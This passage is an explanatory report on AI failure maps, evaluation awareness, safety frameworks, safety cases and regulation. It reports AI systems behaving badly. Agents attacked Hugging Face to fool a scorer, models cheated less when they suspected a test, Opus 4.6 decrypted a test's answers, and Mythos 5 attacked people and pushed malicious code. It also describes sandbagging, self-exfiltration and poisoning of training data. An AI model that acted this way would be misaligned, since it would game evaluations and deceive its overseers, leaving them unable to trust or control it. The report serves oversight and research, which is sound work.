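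Opponents accept that there will be a first time. They object that every new machine differs from the one its engineers tested, as a customer's car differs from the one used in the crash test, and that this matters only if the difference affects the result. For AI, the dangerous difference is that a system might deliberately hide its aims until it could take over. But deceiving a developer is much easier than taking over the world. If AI improves gradually, some systems should attempt deception well before they are capable of a takeover, and researchers could catch them and learn from them.

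The record so far gives this reply some support. Reward hacking appeared in simple games and simulations years before agents attacked Hugging Face to fool a scorer. But Anthropic's experience with its own break-ins suggests that early signs can show what kind of failure to expect but not how large it will be.

Some traits also change quickly from one version to the next. The LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving two Claude models a programming task designed to tempt them to cheat. Some prompts began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

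| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who had studied only Fable 5.1 would have concluded that the line made hardly any difference. This result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

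Experiments on weaker systems are therefore useful for adding failures to a map, but they are poor evidence that no others will appear. That evidence is most convincing when researchers can explain why a failure would show up early, as clumsy deception probably would, and least convincing for an AI that waits to misbehave.

### Failures that a model doesn't show in tests

A model may have a dangerous tendency but not display it because it recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which researchers call test awareness or evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI are declining. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos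 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or behaving differently because of it. How much the 96% matters depends on how much considering the possibility changes the model's behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when the possibility of a test doesn't occur to it. In 1,000 runs, the possibility occurs to it in 960 and not in the other 40.

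| Effect of suspecting a test | Cases that testers would see | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50 | 5% |
| Misbehaves half as often | 26 | 2.6% |
| Never misbehaves | 2 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the measured rate is 25 times too low, and there is about a 13% chance that testers would see no misbehaviour. They could analyse only the 40 runs in which the AI did not suspect a test, but that is a small sample, and those runs may be unusual in other ways.

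Testers therefore most need to know the size of the effect, but there is little evidence about it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states studied each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test seemed to shape what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to indicate that awareness seemed to have shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. In peralice's single task, Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the line about a benchmark as with it.

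Reading what models write won't always reveal that they have noticed a test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who looked inside one of Anthropic's Mythos models found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any working, solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models it tested could manage only six-minute problems. A model that can do this could probably also notice a test without writing that it had.

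Good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence as a result. When Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it saw so much test awareness that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. AISI has urged caution about its own results for the same reason. In one set of AISI tests, Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage already in progress in 7% of cases. Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI can't be sure that it would behave the same way in real use. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better than it did, but the same doubt applies to them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit better training or awareness of the test, either of which would produce the same good scores.

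Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's attack on someone in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if its reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The model could claim that it knew nobody was real, but they found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Developers can also base a safety argument on what a model can't do, instead of on its good behaviour. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely couldn't deceive successfully, whatever its goals. This argument was useful for the Gemini models of the time, but it stops applying as models improve, and a model that routinely considers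 whether it is being tested already has at least part of the ability to work out its circumstances. A capable model might also fail the tests on purpose. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that the company's models could have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

The other remedy is to keep monitoring a model after the tests end. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before wider internal use, but saw the most concerning behaviour only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks on a real network were hard to reproduce in a day. This is a reason to learn from deployment, as long as people can reverse the failures.

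### Can publishing a map cause the failures on it?

Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, some of which now describes how AI systems cheat, deceive their graders and escape from tests. A model might learn from these accounts that an AI is expected to do these things, or learn how to do them.

There is good evidence that documents can have this kind of effect. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, fictional documents about a grader's preferences largely determined whether a late snapshot of o3 kept its promise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to defeat a check they had read about in a published paper. Models can also look things up as they work. In a test of web browsing, Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers online and decrypt the test data instead of solving the problems.

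An ordinary risk report doesn't necessarily make the next model more dangerous. Højmark and colleagues trained their model directly on documents written for the purpose, whereas a few technical reports are a tiny share of normal training data, which already includes decades of fiction about hostile machines. Developers can also filter out such reports, although summaries and forum discussions will be harder to catch. And models learn to cheat from badly designed rewards whether or not they have read about cheating. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the details of a particular test, because a model that knows them can pass without being safe.

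Human attackers raise a similar problem, because a good map shows them the weakest barrier. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. The public might learn that a company's halt command can miss some copies of an agent, a regulator might see how often this happens, and only the company and its evaluators would see how to cause it. The company could publish more once it had fixed the fault. However, most people would have to trust the few with full access, and some faults have no known fix, so their details might never be published.

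### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a stranger objection, which is that preventing small failures may itself be the mistake. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, and a fall from four feet will break a few bones while a fall from higher up could kill her. So a friend should refuse to give it to her. The version for AI has four premises:

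1. A safety failure will happen. By this Cappelen and colleagues mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't adopt safety measures.

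Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. The first is that safety will improve fast enough to prevent the fall altogether. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that safety has to be almost perfect while destruction needs no precision. Even if safety kept pace, one temporary lapse would be enough. The second reply is to soften the landing, as with a net under the climber. They think this faces the same limits and may also delay the failure. The third is that people might learn from the first failure. They respond that if the reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for each climb after that.

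A simple example shows why the argument deserves an answer. Suppose that without safety measures a failure is certain and kills 10,000 people, and that with them any failure would come later and kill a million. Counting only deaths from the first failure, the measures save lives on average only if they reduce the chance of failure to below 1%.

The weak point is the word "first". If 10,000 people died and development carried on as before, the larger disaster could still follow, and refusing the safety measures would only have added to the dead. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it is obviously right if the other two will happen anyway. They reply that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. Their argument therefore works only if small disasters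 make people stop or change course. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI resumed its tests within days of the outage in early July, but Amodei used the later attack on Hugging Face to argue for a slower pace.

Chalk is also a poor comparison for many of the measures a failure map leads to. Offline backups in hospitals, for example, reduce the damage however powerful the AI is. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their second premise is harder to assess for handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber up but also give her something to grab as she fell. A map can also give people a reason to call the climber down, for instance by banning some kinds of AI research, which Cappelen and colleagues mention as one possible consequence of their own argument.

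The argument works best when limited to companies that quietly patch every minor fault and become more confident each time. These companies prevent small failures but miss what those failures would have taught them. They can avoid this by recording each near miss and telling others about it, so that people learn the lesson without anyone having to suffer the failure.

### Signs of how much is missing

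Nobody can prove that a map is complete, but mapmakers can get a rough idea of how incomplete it is. One method comes from counting fish. Suppose that one team finds 40 failure modes in a system, a second team working separately finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so perhaps it found half of all there are:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

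Together the teams listed 50, which suggests that about ten are missing. If they had only six in common, the estimated total would be 200, with 136 missing.

This estimate is usually too low because both teams will find the obvious failures, and teams that learned from the same catalogues will overlook the same things. It also leaves out failures that neither team's method could find, such as those that require a more capable system. A large overlap is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a small one is a clear warning. AISI and Anthropic analysed the Mythos 5 incident separately, and both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, so the failure probably isn't a quirk of one developer's training.

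Researchers can also test a search by checking whether it finds cases they already know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that the company ran after its first one had missed a break-in. The company first looked for transcripts with signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it found. The search found all four known incidents again. This result is encouraging, but a search that misses three in ten such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The search also looked for models that had reached the internet, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of failure.

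Outside review helps less if the reviewers start from the company's own map. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their assessment for METR solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such reviewers can find a bad argument, but they are unlikely to find an incident that the company left out. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red" team argue against the experts making the assessment. For a failure map, the second team should make its own map from scratch before seeing the first team's work.

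## How do such maps enter decisions to release a model today?

Companies release models without waiting for a complete map. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each written a safety framework, a standing policy that lists a few paths to catastrophe and what the company will do when a model gets close to making one of them possible. Even a very dangerous path usually has no threshold or required test if it isn't in the policy.

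### One path through OpenAI's process

One example is the path from a model's hacking skill to something like Amodei's botnet. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, deals with it in six steps, and a forthcoming model called Astra went through several of them in August 2026.

1. OpenAI starts with a threat model. A criminal, a state or the model itself breaks into well-defended systems faster than their owners can repair them.
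2. It sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. A model at the "High" level could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. One at the "Critical" level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many heavily protected systems without human help.
3. Staff test the model. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI's tests of Astra found significant progress in hacking and in writing code as an agent.
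4. Staff add safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, lists more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, and more alignment research.
5. An internal advisory group judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation.
6. The company's leaders decide. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of Astra's development.

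OpenAI reported only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, although the newsletter's headline said the model had crossed it. The difference matters because the 2025 text of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only parts of the work on Astra.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment). According to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models train without an internet connection, the work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards address the attack on Hugging Face fairly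 directly. But the 35-second limit helps only if somebody gives the order, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue.

### What the three frameworks cover

The table compares Anthropic's risk report from August 2026, OpenAI's framework from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Anthropic's report applies the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI was still using its framework in August 2026.

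| Path | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| People using AI to hack | No threat model of its own | Included | Included |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Included | Included | Included |
| A model that works against its developer | Included, in most detail | Under study, without thresholds | Included, as an exploratory approach |
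| Large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs | Left out | Dropped in 2025 | Included |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Left out | Left out | Left out |

A company may guard against a danger even where the table has a gap. Anthropic, for example, has no separate threat model for hacking but puts safeguards against it on the models it releases. For misalignment, Anthropic describes eight paths. In some, a model holds back effort on safety research, plants flaws in code to help a later model, or poisons its successor's training data. In others, it copies itself out of the company or keeps running inside unnoticed. The last two involve other AI developers and major governments.

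OpenAI has published its criteria for choosing among these paths. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring dangers to be measurable excludes many of them, including the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nobody can test a model before release for its contribution to that decline, so it can't get a threshold even if it is as dangerous as the risks that do.

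Many of the catalogues describe how competition between companies wears down safeguards, but in the policies competition appears mostly as a reason to relax requirements. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that the latest major version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also argues that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. This may be true, but it means that the safeguards are weakest when a rival is close behind, which is when they are most needed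 according to the catalogues.

### Ability in place of risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Risk also depends on who can use it, what they want, which safeguards hold and how well the victims defend themselves. Murray and colleagues' formula for yearly harm has four terms, and a hacking test mainly provides evidence about one of them, the chance of success. If a company gives a model to a hundred times as many people, and the same share of them are attackers, the expected harm rises about a hundredfold but the test score stays the same.

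Companies use thresholds anyway because they can test a model's abilities before release but can't count future attackers. This is reasonable if a model below the threshold can't do much harm, but someone has to make that argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that to show a model is safe, a developer must justify the thresholds in its framework as well as show that it followed the framework.

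A threshold also turns a gradual change into a yes-or-no question. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress compared with research done without AI. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the unpublished version. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

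If the standard error of that 1.97 were about 20%, an invented but modest figure, the chance that the true value is above two would be about 47%. The danger is much the same at 1.97 and 2.03, but a company's obligations might differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that these models had crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a reader who saw only "below the threshold" would not have known how close the models were to it.

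### Limits stated as probabilities

Regulators in some other industries set limits on the risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance is that any failure condition that could destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Regulators originally worked this out from accident records:

one serious accident per million flight-hours × 10% caused by aircraft systems ÷ 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions = one in a billion

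The figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each could meet the limit and the total would still be ten times too high. Even aviation's famous number therefore depends on how many failure modes someone has listed. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the yearly probability of an accident that would kill at least 100 people to be below one in 100,000 at a site, and its objective is one in ten million. Between those two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

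To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly risk of an accident is below one in ten million, engineers would need about 30 million years of operation without one. They rely instead on known component failure rates, design rules, and a long history of smaller faults. AI developers have no failure rates for the parts of a neural network and only a short history of smaller faults.

Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues describe a limit for AI under which a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No developer could show today that it had met such a limit, because even for a single kind of ransomware attack, a crime with years of records, Murray and colleagues' estimates spanned a factor of about 200.

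A numerical limit could still be useful if a company chose it early. A company that chooses its limit after seeing the test results can nearly always find one that the model meets. Ziosi and colleagues put the question of how much risk is acceptable in the first stage of risk management, before anyone looks for hazards.

### Safety cases

A developer that considers the remaining risk acceptable can explain why in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues describe three stages: the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the decision-makers read it. All of them should treat the system as unsafe until they find the argument convincing.

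For the hacking path, a developer could argue that even a determined attacker with full use of the model couldn't do serious damage. The evidence would be low scores on hard hacking tests, with a margin for improvement. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the margin covers a year of better tools and prompts and some further training. Under the sketch, the developer has to write a new case once a model exceeds that margin.

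Alternatively, the developer could accept that the model is able to do serious damage but argue that safeguards make this unlikely. The model refuses dangerous requests, monitors catch most of those that get through, and the company bans the people responsible. This is harder to establish because it requires evidence for each safeguard and evidence that one trick won't defeat them all. A developer might also argue that the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if it could, which requires evidence about its aims.

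OpenAI could hardly rely on the argument from inability for Astra's hacking skills after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case but left out much of what makes it work. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, which formally adopted the method in Britain in 1965, start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, and argue that the model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

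Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover much earlier choices. A developer might have to explain why it didn't change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or why it chose a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. They also object to the suggestion, in another paper on AI safety cases, that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. They fear "paper safety", where staff produce a document to approve a decision they have already made.

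The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention that developers could use a safety case to decide whether to begin training. Even with better paperwork, though, AI developers often couldn't say how a change in training would affect a model's behaviour, whereas an aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker beam will strengthen a wing. OpenAI, for example, linked its agents' unauthorised communication to their training only after the attack on Hugging Face.

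Even so, the misconfigured networks, impossible exercises and disabled safeguards behind the incidents of 2026 all came from choices or mistakes people made during development, so a safety case that began only at release wouldn't have covered them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do.

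### Anthropic's judgement that the risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is built much like a safety case. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly better overall. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had judged the misalignment risk from that summer's models to be very low but "not fully negligible". In the August 2026 report, the company raised its rating to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support "very low".

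The argument consists of eight claims. The first, an argument from inability, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that the company relies on. Later claims are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting most of what a model does is very unlikely, and that staff would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. If a model did have such widespread misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would work, so for this case the company relies mainly on the misalignment not being there.

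Several claims about a model's safety can fail together. Much of the evidence that a model isn't misaligned is that nobody has seen misalignment, which means little if the model can hide its aims. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that staff would prevent the resulting harm. The chance of harm is then 0.4%. If models can hide their aims, the chance of misalignment might be 10%, and the chance of harm would be 4% even if the safeguards worked as well as before. They probably wouldn't, because a model that can hide its aims from testers can probably hide its actions from monitors.

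Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public but included in the internal version made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

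Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR responded to the company's comments with only minor changes that didn't affect its conclusions. But the withheld examples are still private, so other people have to rely on METR's account of what they imply. The review appeared 97 days after the date the report covers, so it could influence what Anthropic did next but not how the company had already been using those models.

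It was also not the first time that METR accepted a conclusion but not the argument for it.

| Anthropic's judgement | METR's response |
|---|---|
| February 2026: very low risk of a catastrophe from automated research | May: the conclusion is right, but the evidence in the report doesn't establish it. |
| August 2026: low risk from misalignment | October: probably right, mainly because the models' abilities are limited. |
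| August 2026: low catastrophic risk from automated research, with a speed-up still below two | November: the risk was low, but the models may have crossed the early-warning threshold. |

The February report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected its conclusion, but it agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in the areas that mattered.

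The agreements of May and October therefore both depend mainly on what models couldn't yet do, and will stop applying as models improve. Anthropic will then need to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, for which METR found the evidence weaker.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The second problem must have looked serious, because two months earlier hundreds of agents had left their assigned task to attack Hugging Face.

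The tests that stopped the launch measured the model's behaviour, which the ability thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework do not cover. A company that looked only at ability could have concluded that the model needed strong protection against misuse, added it and released the model. The decision depended on a standard outside those thresholds, which are the part of the framework that is clearest to the public.

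Outsiders had only a company statement and news reports. To check the decision, they would need to know which tests OpenAI ran, how the model scored, what the pass mark was and when the company set it. A company has less reason to exaggerate a model's flaws than its strengths, so the public can reasonably believe the problems were real. It is much harder to tell whether earlier models would have passed the same tests.

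OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and has said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A working process should have that effect, but repeated testing also gives a flawed model more chances to pass. Suppose a model with a serious hidden flaw has a 10% chance of passing. If a developer tests five versions that all have the flaw, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The danger is greater if the developer uses the failed tests to guide training, because the model may learn to pass without losing the flaw. Outsiders would therefore need to know how many versions had failed before one passed, and whether the final tests were new, to judge the result.

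### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outsiders a closer view. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or rivals, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also mentions that companies pledged in an accord at the White House to work with outside evaluators. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

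In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is a fair reason to keep a training method secret, and possibly a safety reason too, but the redactions make the most important judgements the hardest for anyone else to check. METR published a table of which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

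OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four groups that work on-site within an agreed scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is governed by rules that include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope could matter more than the redactions, because an evaluator allowed to examine only the monitoring system will probably not discover that the test environment has a route to the internet.

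Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Because METR reviews both companies, a failure mode it overlooks could go unnoticed at both. Evaluators can publicly criticise a company's decision, but neither company has given them the power to stop a release.

### Internal use

In its August report, Anthropic considers a catastrophe from customers' use of a misaligned model less likely than one from use inside the company. People usually talk about release as the moment of decision, but safeguards can be weaker before it. Anthropic describes it as standard to run hacking tests without the cyber safeguards that released models have. This makes sense because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. The company then needs other barriers, and in four tests the main one, isolation from the internet, was missing.

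The frameworks cover internal deployment unevenly. Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, and OpenAI now lists alignment tests and close monitoring for this stage. Google's 2025 framework calls for a safety case before large-scale internal use if a model reaches a threshold for automating AI research. But for most misuse thresholds it focuses on external launches, because outsiders need access to a model to misuse it.

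METR has tried assessing companies instead of launches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during a single month, to assess the risk that they could set up a rogue deployment. In a progress report, METR (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its authority and by how deceptive it was. METR prefers periodic reviews of a whole company because the most dangerous model may be one that the company never plans to sell. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. However, a company could start using a much stronger model the day after a review ends.

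### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

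A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks by considering broad categories, such as threats to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and by taking account of past incidents. They must then write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must not go ahead if the risk isn't acceptable, but each developer chooses the levels of risk it will accept, within general rules about justifying them and leaving a safety margin.

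It is less clear how far these duties apply before a model is released. The Act covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a developer's agents attacked somebody during a test, the developer could argue that the exemption applies. A regulator could answer that the duty to assess risks from development would then mean very little.

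California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion.

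SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyber attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
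- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't require a developer to look for anything else. It doesn't cover a gradual loss of human influence, because that involves no single incident. The duty to report safety incidents is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. Such an incident might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke that deception.

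Because SB 53 holds developers to what they have published, it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that might be penalised for breaking an ambitious promise has an obvious reason to put that promise in a document the law doesn't enforce. Calvin criticises Anthropic for writing a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei again defends the company by saying it needs flexibility.

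The European code is therefore the only one of these instruments that clearly requires a search beyond a fixed list, and only for companies that choose to comply by following it. An official can easily check whether a developer has tested for four named risks, but the wider duty is hard to enforce because a developer could meet it with a short meeting and a note that nobody thought of any others. Officials could learn more by asking which other failures the staff considered, why they rejected each one, and what evidence would change their minds.

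## What would have to be known before development goes ahead?

Even if a developer fully answered those questions from an official, somebody would still have to decide whether the answers were good enough for work on a stronger model to continue. People who largely agree about the dangers disagree about who has to make that case and what would settle it.

### Stop until the builders can show it is safe

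In October 2025, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and thousands of other people signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build it. Drug regulation works in a similar way, since a company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

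The scientific condition is about evidence, while the public one is about consent, because a catastrophe would also kill people who had no say in building the system. The signatories don't explain how to measure either. For example, the statement doesn't specify whether it would be enough for a survey to find that 70% of researchers considered a plan safe, or whether it would take 95%.

MIRI's researchers have worked out how a halt could work in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, and would monitor smaller runs down to 10²². People could keep using existing AI. Because the members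 wouldn't trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how owners used them.

A cap on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year (an invented rate), after *t* years a run at the cap could achieve what takes 10²⁴ × 2^*t* operations today. After five years that would be 3.2 × 10²⁵, well above the European threshold. The draft therefore also bans research that advances toward superintelligence. Inspectors would find such research much harder to police than chips, because people can share an idea for a better algorithm by email.

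The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would also start with a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The deal could follow the project's own Plan A or a slower Plan S, for which Lifland links to MIRI's draft. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would turn to what Lifland calls Plan B and resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

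Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario in which countries coordinate before the United States regulates seriously at home. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better in reality.

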